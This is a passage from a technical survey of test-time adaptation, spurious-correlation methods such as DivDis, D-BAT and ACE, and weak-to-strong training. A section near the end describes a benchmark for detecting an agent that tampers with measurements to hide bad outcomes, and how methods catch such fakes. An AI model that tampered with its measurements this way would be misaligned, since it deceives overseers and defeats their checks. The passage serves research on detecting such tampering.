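On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose while worst-group accuracy fell, so anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that adaptation had worked.

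It is unclear whether balancing was active in these tests. The appendix of *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* describes balancing as part of SENTRY and mentions removing only the loss on labelled source data, which suggests that balancing was kept. The released code cannot confirm this because it lists only Tent, EATA and SAR as baselines. Balanced sampling is also difficult when a method processes each batch once and cannot draw from the whole target set.

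The results show that SENTRY as a whole failed to protect the worst groups, but they are weak evidence about balancing in particular. The losses could have come from the consistency test, which relies on altered copies, as MEMO does. Even with balancing active, there would have been little to correct on Colored MNIST, where both classes and both colours are about equally common in the test set. Waterbirds is closer to the harmful case, because its backgrounds are evenly split but fewer than a quarter of its images show waterbirds. But pushing the network to predict the rarer class more often could also have improved accuracy on waterbirds on land.

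### When the target proportions are unknown

Engineers rarely know the class proportions of unlabelled data. Assuming an even split is risky, as Prabhu and colleagues found when they adapted a network from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. They made some digits rarer in the unlabelled training set while keeping its size fixed, and tested on the usual test digits. The unadapted network was 68.1% accurate.

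| Ratio of most to least common digit | 1 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstaPBM | 90.7% | 77.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| SENTRY | 92.9% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

InstaPBM, an earlier method with the same diversity term, went from a large gain to a small loss. Prabhu and colleagues explain that rewarding predictions spread evenly across classes can do harm when most images in a batch come from a few common classes, and that balanced sampling makes such batches less likely. But the two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diversity term.

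Class proportions can also vary over time. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* tested its reweighting on corrupted ImageNet photographs sorted by class, so the overall proportions were even but each batch came mostly from one class. With a ResNet-50, accuracy dropped from 48.8% on shuffled photographs to 38.2% on sorted ones. Averaging the predicted class proportions over more batches made the drop smaller, from 49.7% on shuffled photographs to 46.8% on sorted ones.

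*Universal Test Time Adaptation Through Weight Ensembling Diversity Weighting and Prior* (Marsden, 2024) takes the opposite approach and adjusts predictions to follow changes in class proportions. In the same comparison, its method, ROID, raised accuracy on the sorted photographs from 39.8% to 86.4% with one network but lowered it from 31.4% to 2.7% with another. Knowing which class is currently common helps on sorted data, but a method that infers this from its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

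The standard way to estimate target proportions assumes *label shift*, in which the class proportions change but the examples within each class look the same as before. In symbols, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. If $\pi_j$ is the unknown target share of class $j$, the classifier's predictions on the target data must then satisfy

$$P_{\text{target}}(\hat{y} = i) = \sum_j P_{\text{source}}(\hat{y} = i \mid y = j)\, \pi_j$$

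The left side requires only unlabelled target data, and held-out source data give the probabilities on the right, so an engineer can solve the equations for the proportions. *BBSE* (black box shift estimation) uses this approach.

A broken spurious correlation violates the assumption. Waterbirds in the target data appear over land far more often than waterbirds in the source data, so photographs within the class have changed even if each kind of bird looks the same. In the two-feature example, suppose that the spurious sign agrees with the label in 95% of the source data. The strong-shortcut classifier then predicts $+1$ for 95.7% of the source examples in class $+1$ and for 4.3% of those in class $-1$. Solving the equations for the two uneven kinds of target data gives these estimates:

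| Target data | Predicted share of $+1$ | Estimated share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes even, spurious sign $+1$ in 90% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 50% |
| Class $+1$ in 90%, spurious sign even | 56.3% | 56.9% | 90% |

The procedure has in effect estimated the proportions of the spurious sign. A constraint based on these estimates would leave the shortcut's predictions almost unchanged in both cases, without the benefit that the correct proportions could have brought.

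BBSE also performed badly in Prabhu and colleagues' comparisons, where both the class proportions and the appearance of the images changed. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, it averaged 55.3%, compared with 66.8% for an unadapted network. On a version of Office-Home with deliberately reversed class proportions, BBSE averaged 44.3% and the unadapted network 54.4%.

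More reliable proportions have to come from outside the model. A hospital may know how common a disease is among its patients, or someone could label a random sample of the target data. With 100 labels and two classes, the standard error of each class's estimated share is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an even split from a 90–10 split.

If the source data record the spurious feature, as group DRO also requires, a weaker assumption is available. Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022) propose a method called Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation, which trains a classifier to predict the label $y$ and the spurious feature $z$ together. It then reweights the predictions for a change in the joint proportions of the two:

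$$P_{\text{target}}(y, z \mid x) \propto P_{\text{source}}(y, z \mid x)\, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y, z)}{P_{\text{source}}(y, z)}$$

For the Waterbirds dataset, this means estimating the shares of all four groups instead of just the shares of the two kinds of bird. Waterbirds can then appear over land more often than before, as long as the photographs within each group look the same as before. The two-feature example meets this condition exactly.

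## Training several classifiers to disagree

Selection rules and class-balance constraints are meant to improve the pseudo-labels of a single classifier. They don't work if the core feature predicts the source labels no better than the shortcut does. Suppose every waterbird in the source photographs appears over water and every landbird over land. A classifier that recognises the birds and one that recognises the backgrounds will both get every source label right, and more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

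This is a *complete spurious correlation*. It is an extreme case of *underspecification*, in which several classifiers fit the source data equally well but label the target data differently. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the problem with the set

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f : L(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

which contains every classifier $f$ whose source loss $L$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Under a complete correlation, the background classifier belongs to this set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Group DRO cannot exclude it, because no source photograph belongs to a conflicting group.

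In the two-feature example, a least-squares classifier trained on such data would weight the core and spurious features equally. This is the tipping point, where self-training changes nothing. If the spurious feature starts with 10% more weight, three rounds of training on all the pseudo-labels, without source data, raise the ratio of spurious to core weight from 1.10 to 1.24, then 1.60, then 2.81. Real networks often start with a larger imbalance.

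An engineer can train several classifiers that all fit the source labels but disagree on the target data, and then choose among them.

### Networks with different built-in preferences

One way to make classifiers differ is to restrict the information each one can use. Jain, Tsipras and Madry do this in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021). Some of their networks receive only the edges in an image, extracted by a standard edge detector such as Canny, so they have to rely on shape. Another network, BagNet, classifies an image from small patches and tends to rely on texture.

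A network that self-trains learns only from its own labels, so it keeps relying on any undesirable feature it used to produce them. In *co-training*, two networks with different restrictions each learn from the other's pseudo-labels. The table shows accuracy in one of the paper's experiments.

| Network | Labelled data only | After self-training | After co-training with the other restricted network |
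|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 14.0% | 17.6% | – |
| BagNet | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% |
| Edges only (Canny) | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% |

The gap between 14.0% and 56.0% suggests that the unrestricted network relied on a feature that edge detection removes, such as colour or texture. Self-training barely helped the unrestricted network or BagNet, while co-training brought BagNet almost level with its partner. An unrestricted network trained on the pair's pseudo-labels then reached about 58%.

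BagNet's poor labels did little harm to its partner network, possibly because mistakes caused by texture look random to a network given only edges, so it can average them out.

The edge-based network gained about as much from self-training alone as from co-training, so nearly all the added benefit of co-training went to BagNet. The method therefore depends on at least one restriction that removes the shortcut. Edge detection probably wouldn't do this for Waterbirds, since waves and tree trunks in the background have edges too.

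### DivDis: independent predictions

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, *DivDis*, does not require anyone to name the features in advance. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, usually two. The loss is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction of head $f_i$ on a target example, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

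The term $L(f_i)$ is the ordinary loss on source labels, so every head has to fit them. The term $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data:

$$I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target examples that one head assigns to class $a$ and the other to class $b$. The sum is zero if one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The last term keeps each head's predicted class proportions close to an assumed distribution $p(y)$, such as the source proportions. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every target example the same label.

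Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every target example, yet both use the same features. Such a pair has as much mutual information as two identical classifiers, so the DivDis loss penalises both.

Once the heads differ, someone labels the target examples on which they disagree most (16 by default) and keeps the head that gets the most right.

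To test this, Lee and colleagues made *Waterbirds-CC*, a version of Waterbirds whose source data contain only the aligned groups. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on it. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both networks had learned to rely on the background.

They also joined handwritten zeros and ones to photographs of cars and trucks, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment. When the digit and the vehicle matched in every source image, ordinary training and group DRO classified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy.

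On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4% at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student and 67.7% for Pseudo-Label. However, DivDis had the advantage of using labelled target images to choose its head. The result also does not show which features the heads used.

### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate classifiers one after another. Their method is *D-BAT*, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training". The first classifier trains on the source labels as usual. The second also trains on them, with an additional penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty for one example is

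$$-\log\bigl(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\bigr)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for the same class. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels drawn from these predictions would differ. If both classifiers give waterbird 95%, the penalty is 2.35. If one gives waterbird 95% and the other gives landbird 95%, it falls to 0.10.

D-BAT comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose the correct target classifier, which is unknown, is one of those that fit the source data perfectly. Then the first classifier's target error cannot exceed its largest disagreement on target data with any other classifier in that set. D-BAT therefore looks for the classifier that disagrees with the first one most. Pagliardini and colleagues tried training both classifiers at once, but found it unstable.

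They also prove that the method can separate features in a simple case. Two binary features both equal the label throughout the source data, and the first classifier uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contain combinations of the two features that are absent from the source data, the second classifier learns to use only the other feature.

The table shows target accuracy when the unlabelled examples came from the target data. For each task, the D-BAT figure is for whichever of the two classifiers had the higher validation accuracy.

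| Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | Colour | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Coat or dress | Attached digit | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Car or truck | Attached digit | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Not recorded | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Office-Home | Not recorded | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The largest gains were among the digit, clothing and vehicle tasks, where the spurious correlation was complete. The unlabelled examples could also come from outside the target data. Accuracy was 58.0% on the vehicles when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, and 88.8% on Camelyon17 when they came from another hospital.

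### ACE: disagreement on a chosen share

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, argue that classifiers based on the bird and on the background should disagree about some target photographs but not others. A waterbird on water should get the same label from both. Their method, *ACE*, therefore trains for disagreement only on a limited number of examples. With two heads and two classes, it works as follows:

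1. Train both heads on the source labels.
2. For each target example, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely they are to predict waterbird and landbird, respectively, and how likely they are to predict the reverse.
3. For each of these two combinations, select the $k$ examples with the highest product.
4. Train the heads on the opposite labels in that combination, and ignore the remaining target examples.
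5. Repeat the selection for each batch, raising $k$ gradually from zero.

Suppose the first head gives the gull in the bamboo forest a 60% probability of being a waterbird, and the second gives it 30%. The product is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ for the first head predicting waterbird and the second landbird, and $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ for the reverse. If 0.42 is among the $k$ highest values, ACE trains the first head to label the gull a waterbird and the second to label it a landbird.

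Training the heads to disagree is self-training with a selection rule, except that each pseudo-label is a pair of conflicting labels. Small initial differences between the heads grow, much as a small preference for one feature grows in ordinary self-training.

Because ACE trains on hard labels, it also moves each head's decision boundary away from the selected examples and towards sparse regions of the data. ACE depends on the two boundaries ending up in different sparse regions, one between the kinds of bird and the other between the kinds of scene.

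### Why the target mixture matters

The *mix rate* is the share of target examples on which two candidate features, or classifiers built on them, disagree. For example, suppose that half of 100 target photographs show waterbirds and half have water in the background. At a mix rate of 0.1, 45 show waterbirds on water, 45 show landbirds on land, 5 show waterbirds on land and 5 show landbirds on water. A perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would disagree on the 10 photographs where bird and background don't match.

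When each head splits its predictions evenly between the two classes, the DivDis loss is lowest at 50 disagreements, because two independent heads would disagree half the time. The D-BAT penalty is lowest at 100. ACE requires a minimum amount of disagreement, called the *mix rate lower bound*, which the engineer sets. The table shows how far each is from the number of disagreements between the correct pair.

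| Conflicting photographs | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 too many | 90 too many | Compatible | 40 too many |
| 50 | Compatible | 50 too many | Compatible | Compatible |
| 100 | 50 too few | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct pair's mutual information is 0.37, so DivDis can lower its loss by making the heads disagree on aligned photographs. The conflict is stronger for D-BAT. If both classifiers are 95% confident in every prediction, the correct pair's average agreement penalty is 2.13. A second classifier that gave every photograph a probability of 50% would have a penalty of 0.69.

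The source labels counteract this, because the aligned target photographs resemble source photographs that both classifiers must label correctly. This may be why D-BAT can work at a mix rate near 0.5, as in the vehicle task, where the digits were attached at random. The same effect makes the penalty's weight important. Daniels and colleagues note that D-BAT's developers found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

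Daniels and colleagues prove the general version of this result. The D-BAT penalty is lowest for the correct pair only at a mix rate of 1. The DivDis mutual-information term is lowest for the correct pair only when the two features are independent in the target data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if the features are evenly split and 0.18 if each feature is $+1$ in 90% of examples. The ACE target loss is lowest for the correct pair whenever the lower bound for each kind of disagreement does not exceed that kind's true rate.

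The correct pair of heads satisfies ACE, but incorrect pairs can too. If 50 photographs conflict and the bound is 0.1, two heads that disagree on only 10 of them also satisfy ACE, and both could rely mostly on the background.

Daniels and colleagues trained each method on six image and text datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT had its best at 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did better than the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above but did badly at lower rates. Gradually raising $k$ substantially reduced the harm from setting the bound too high.

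D-BAT also did poorly on datasets where neither feature was much easier to learn than the other. The first classifier may then use both features, so training a second to disagree with it does not isolate either one.

The engineer also needs to know something about the balance between the two kinds of disagreement. Selecting the same number of each worked better on balanced datasets, while pooling the two kinds and selecting the highest products overall worked better on unbalanced ones.

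### When a few source examples break the rule

In the original Waterbirds source data, bird type and background are not perfectly correlated. The exceptions help to identify the core feature, but they make it harder to train a head that classifies by background. If every head has to match the bird labels, that head is penalised for calling a waterbird on land a landbird.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on this dataset:

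| Method | Bird accuracy, average | Background accuracy, average | Bird accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher bound separated the two features best. Its lead over DivDis in the worst group is small compared with the 8-point standard deviation across DivDis runs. When the second head trained on correct background labels instead, D-BAT's average bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. This suggests that D-BAT's first classifier had not learned a clean background rule.

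The original papers report better results for the rival methods. Pagliardini and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT on Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% for DivDis when they tuned it by average accuracy, and 85.6% when they tuned it by worst-group accuracy. The results evidently depend a good deal on tuning and on when training stops.

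DivDis needs less information for tuning than some alternatives. *JTT*, which trains a network twice and gives extra weight to examples it first got wrong, reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group when tuned with group labels, but 62.5% without them. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% with or without group labels, well below JTT's 81.1% with them but above its 40.6% without them.

### Choosing the right classifier

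After successful training, one classifier relies on the bird and another on the background. The source labels and unlabelled photographs fit both the task of naming birds and the task of naming backgrounds, so someone has to provide more information to determine which classifier to keep.

A few labels may be enough to identify the better head. With two classes, exactly one of two heads is right whenever they disagree. Suppose the better head is right on 80% of those examples, and someone labels 16 typical ones. The better head will get more of the 16 right than the other head 99.3% of the time. If the 16 labelled examples are instead a random sample of the target data, and the mix rate is 0.1, there is a 19% chance that none of them conflicts.

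Lee and colleagues found that one well-chosen label was enough to choose between the classifiers in the task that combined digits and vehicles. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 target labels had higher worst-group accuracy than two other methods with 128. One of these methods trained a network on the source data and the extra labels, and the other retrained only the last layer of an already trained network. DivDis needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two classifiers.

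A person can also choose a head without target labels by looking at which part of an image affects each one. In one source image of a digit and a vehicle, heat maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. But this requires someone who knows which region should matter and can recognise it in the heat map. Even then, a heat map of a tissue image might highlight the same cells whether the network used their shape or their stain.

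Papers usually report accuracy as if the right classifier had already been chosen. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to features in their main comparisons. Pagliardini and colleagues chose a classifier by validation accuracy, which cannot distinguish between two classifiers that are both perfect on the source data unless the validation data break the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

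### Detecting tampered measurements

Knowing how two features can disagree may be enough to identify the right classifier without target labels. Daniels and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in a benchmark for *measurement tampering detection*. In this setting, an agent acts and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good, but the agent may tamper with them to hide a bad outcome.

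In a trusted set of examples, the measurements are always accurate, so they are good exactly when the outcome is good. The untrusted set also contains *fake positives*, where the measurements are good but the outcome is bad. These occur at a rate of about 10%.

The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the true outcome and the measurements can disagree only when the outcome is bad and the measurements look good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE for only that kind of disagreement, with a bound of 0.1. The head to keep is the one that predicts a bad outcome when the two heads disagree.

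The tests used two small language models, one on the *Diamond in a Vault* dataset and the other on *Generated Stories*. Each method's score was the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. The best method, a probe for evidence of tampering, scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within about 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it clearly beat the simpler baselines but not the probe. DivDis did worse than ACE on both datasets.

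The probe learns from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, so it needs the individual measurements and some tampering attempts that fail. ACE instead treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled, which could be useful if an agent always tampered with every measurement and left no contradictions. However, methods in this benchmark start from a network that has already learned to predict the measurements, so untrusted measurements may still have influenced the features ACE used.

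### Averaging instead of choosing

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all use source data to keep their classifiers consistent with the source labels. Those data are usually unavailable in test-time adaptation. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* applies a similar idea in that setting by averaging the predictions of several adapted copies of a model.

The paper proves that entropy cannot identify the right solution. With two classes, entropy is the same for a logit difference of $z$ as for $-z$. A prediction made with 95% confidence has an entropy of 0.20 whether it labels a gull a waterbird or a landbird. Two models can therefore be equally certain about the target data yet give opposite labels to any part of it.

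The method minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell(\theta_i) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K)$$

where $\ell(\theta_i)$ is the entropy loss of copy $i$ and $\Omega$ is a penalty for being too similar. One version of $\Omega$ rewards different predictions, as D-BAT does. Another spreads out the copies' weights. The input-response penalty, which keeps the copies from reacting alike to changes in the input, did best on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST.

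| Method | Waterbirds, average | Colored MNIST, average |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 81.9% | 56.3% |
| DeYO | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Several copies, no penalty | 87.9% | 79.2% |
| Several copies, input-response penalty | 89.2% | 81.3% |

Averaging several copies accounted for about half of the gain over DeYO. The main experiments used three copies, which roughly tripled the computation needed to make predictions. The approach did not always perform best. When ResNet-50 was adapted to a mixture of 15 image corruptions, it scored 34.4% with the input-response penalty, while a single network adapted with SAR scored 38.1%.

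The gains on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are not strong evidence that the method finds the core feature, because they are gains in average accuracy and the method also uses DeYO's shape test to select examples. All the copies start from the same source model, so if that model has a strong shortcut, most of the copies may keep it, and so will their average. If one copy classifies by the bird and another by the background, with equal confidence, their average is undecided on a photograph where the two conflict. Averaging can reduce the risk from one bad adaptation run, but it does not provide the information needed to choose between features.

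### Disagreement about the wrong feature

Classifiers can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a new camera gives every target photograph a slight tint. A second classifier could predict from the background in untinted photographs and reverse that prediction in tinted ones. It would fit the source labels perfectly and contradict a background classifier on every target photograph. This would minimise the D-BAT penalty without either classifier learning anything about birds.

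Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT may introduce a new shortcut if telling source data from unlabelled data is easier than learning another useful feature. DivDis penalises a complete reversal, but a head that reversed its answers only on the brighter half of the target photographs could still make predictions nearly independent of another head's. ACE limits how many examples the heads must disagree on, but does not specify what they should disagree about.

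In such cases, labels may show that one classifier is better than the other even though neither is good. The tampering benchmark carries a similar risk. Its untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones, so two heads could disagree about difficult examples instead of tampered ones.

Adding heads increases the chance that one of them uses the core feature. In a simple two-dimensional task, 20 DivDis heads together covered the range of linear classifiers that fit the source data. But choosing among more heads takes more labels, and the number of ways they can disagree grows quickly. With $F$ heads and two classes, there are $2^F - 2$ such combinations for ACE to cover, or 30 for five heads, and its experiments used only two heads.

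Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of source and target data, so that the heads could not use a tint to tell the two sets apart. The penalty would have to be selective, because source data in which bird and background are completely correlated contain no waterbirds on land. A penalty that hid every difference between the two sets could also hide the examples that separate the bird from the background.

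## Stronger students and language models trained on model-made labels

Training classifiers to disagree can lead them to learn a second feature, but someone still has to choose which one to keep. Pretraining the student may provide some of the information needed to make that choice. If a network has already learned from millions of varied photographs to represent birds separately from their surroundings, a weaker classifier's labels may be enough for it to learn the intended task, even if many are wrong.

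### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-strong training* fine-tunes a capable pretrained model on labels from a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems abler than themselves. If such a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably judge whether the code was safe. In the experiments, a small model takes the place of the people:

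1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Let the teacher label new examples, and fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

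In one image experiment, the teacher scored 56.6% on ImageNet. A student trained on the teacher's labels scored 64.2%, and the same student trained on true labels scored 74.9%. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore recovered 41.5% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

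As in gradual self-training, smaller steps sometimes helped. Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size improved the results on chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on the chatbot replies.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the student on its own predictions as well. For a task with two classes, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability for class 1 and $f_w(x)$ the teacher's. The loss is

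$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x), f_w(x)\bigr) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\bigr)$$

where CE is cross-entropy and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's *hardened* prediction, equal to 1 if $f(x) > t$ and 0 otherwise. This is the same as training on a single target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat{f}_t(x)$.

Suppose the teacher gives the gull in the bamboo forest a 10% probability of being a waterbird. The table shows the target probability for waterbird.

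| Student's hardened prediction | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 10% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Landbird | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

Once $\alpha$ exceeds one half, the target always gives the most weight to the class the student predicts, whatever the teacher's label. The teacher influences training mainly at the start. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes one half after about 13% of training.

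The threshold $t$ divides the examples into two classes without discarding the uncertain ones, unlike $\tau$ in ordinary self-training. The method sets $t$ for each batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it. If the student gives class 1 a probability above 50% on 20 examples in a batch of 32, only the 16 with the highest probabilities receive a hard label of 1.

This class-balance constraint suited these tasks because the researchers had approximately balanced the classes, though it had little effect for most tasks and pairs of models. For uneven classes, they recommend computing the class proportions from the teacher's predictions, but a teacher that has learned a shortcut can get those proportions wrong.

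With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested it on judging harmlessness, using the much smaller GPT-2 models, and found only a slight improvement.

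### Errors that a student can copy

The confidence loss helps if the student has begun to classify the gull by its shape before $\alpha$ becomes large. If the student has instead learned the teacher's background rule, both parts of the target favour landbird, and the loss makes the student more certain of the mistake. The outcome depends mainly on whether the student can easily learn the rule behind the teacher's errors.

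Burns and colleagues tested this with classifiers built on a language model's internal features for science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly, and it improved little on its teachers. When the researchers replaced the teachers' errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to one teacher's labels, the student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the change, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

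In another experiment, the researchers deliberately planted a shortcut by adding a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could match its training labels by copying the stated answer. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on some tasks, but it couldn't generally overcome a cue this easy to use.

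When no cue was planted, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. This encouraging result may not carry over to human supervision, because a model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes.

When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the chatbot replies often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student came to match the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires true labels. This shows error reinforcement in general rather than shortcut amplification, since the experiment doesn't identify a feature that the errors have in common.

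### Minority shares in the two datasets

Liu and colleagues found that a student gains less when the minority share (the share of conflicting examples) differs between the teacher's labelled data ($\eta_\ell$) and the unlabelled data ($\eta_u$).

Their model is a linear regression in which the teacher represents the core features and the group in a more entangled way than the student does. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in completely unrelated ways and there are unlimited pseudo-labels. Apart from a common factor, their errors are then

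$$\text{teacher: } p_T + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 m, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 m$$

$\eta_t$ is the minority share of the test data, $p_T$ measures the complexity of the teacher's representation of the groups, and $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The table uses $p_T = 3$, $m = 30$ and a test set split evenly between the groups.

| Minority share, labelled | Minority share, unlabelled | Teacher's error | Student's error |
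|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Balancing the unlabelled data makes the student worse when 5% of the teacher's training examples come from the minority group. The teacher is most accurate near the average background of its training data, just as a line fitted to noisy points is most accurate near their average. If the student cannot represent the background the way the teacher does, it learns how the teacher behaves at the average background of the unlabelled data. When that average differs from the average in the teacher's training data, the student copies the teacher where the teacher is less reliable.

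In this case, the student's error doesn't depend on $\eta_t$, so it is the same in both groups. A mismatch makes the student less accurate in both groups without widening the gap between them.

At the other extreme, when both models represent the groups identically, the student's error from the spurious correlation equals the teacher's, whatever the mix of unlabelled data. A stronger student therefore helps most when it represents the groups differently from its teacher.

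In the theory, the teacher errs only because its labels are limited and noisy, and it would be perfect with unlimited labels. This leaves out shortcuts that might persist with more data, such as when a network relies on backgrounds because they are easier to learn.

### Four image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues then tested these predictions on four image datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Original minority share |
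|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |

They created BG-COCO from photographs of pets and scenes. They formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pretrained image networks, kept the networks' features fixed, and trained only the final classification layer. Training on the pseudo-labels could therefore change only how the student weighted its existing features.

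When the labelled data were balanced, adding minority examples to the unlabelled data raised worst-group accuracy for all ten pairs on Waterbirds and BG-COCO and for nine of ten on BFFHQ.

When the labelled data kept their original imbalance and the unlabelled data were equally imbalanced, students on average still improved on their teachers. As the unlabelled data became balanced, the gain in worst-group accuracy shrank for eight of ten teacher-student pairs on Waterbirds and seven of ten on each of BFFHQ and BG-COCO. On ImageNet-9, which has no clearly defined worst group, the gain in average accuracy shrank for nine pairs.

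### Retraining on the student's confident examples

The remedy in the paper adds a second round of training. After the student has learned from the teacher's labels, the method ranks the unlabelled examples by the *student's* confidence and keeps a fixed fraction of the most confident. It then retrains the student on the *teacher's* labels for those examples, using the generalised cross-entropy loss

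$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the pseudo-label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, an example's pull on the weights is $p^{\,q}$ times its pull under cross-entropy. At $q = 0.7$, a pseudo-label to which the student gives a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its pull, while one to which it gives 1% keeps only 4%. The loss thus tolerates wrong labels that the student already finds implausible. If the student agrees with a wrong label, the loss offers little protection.

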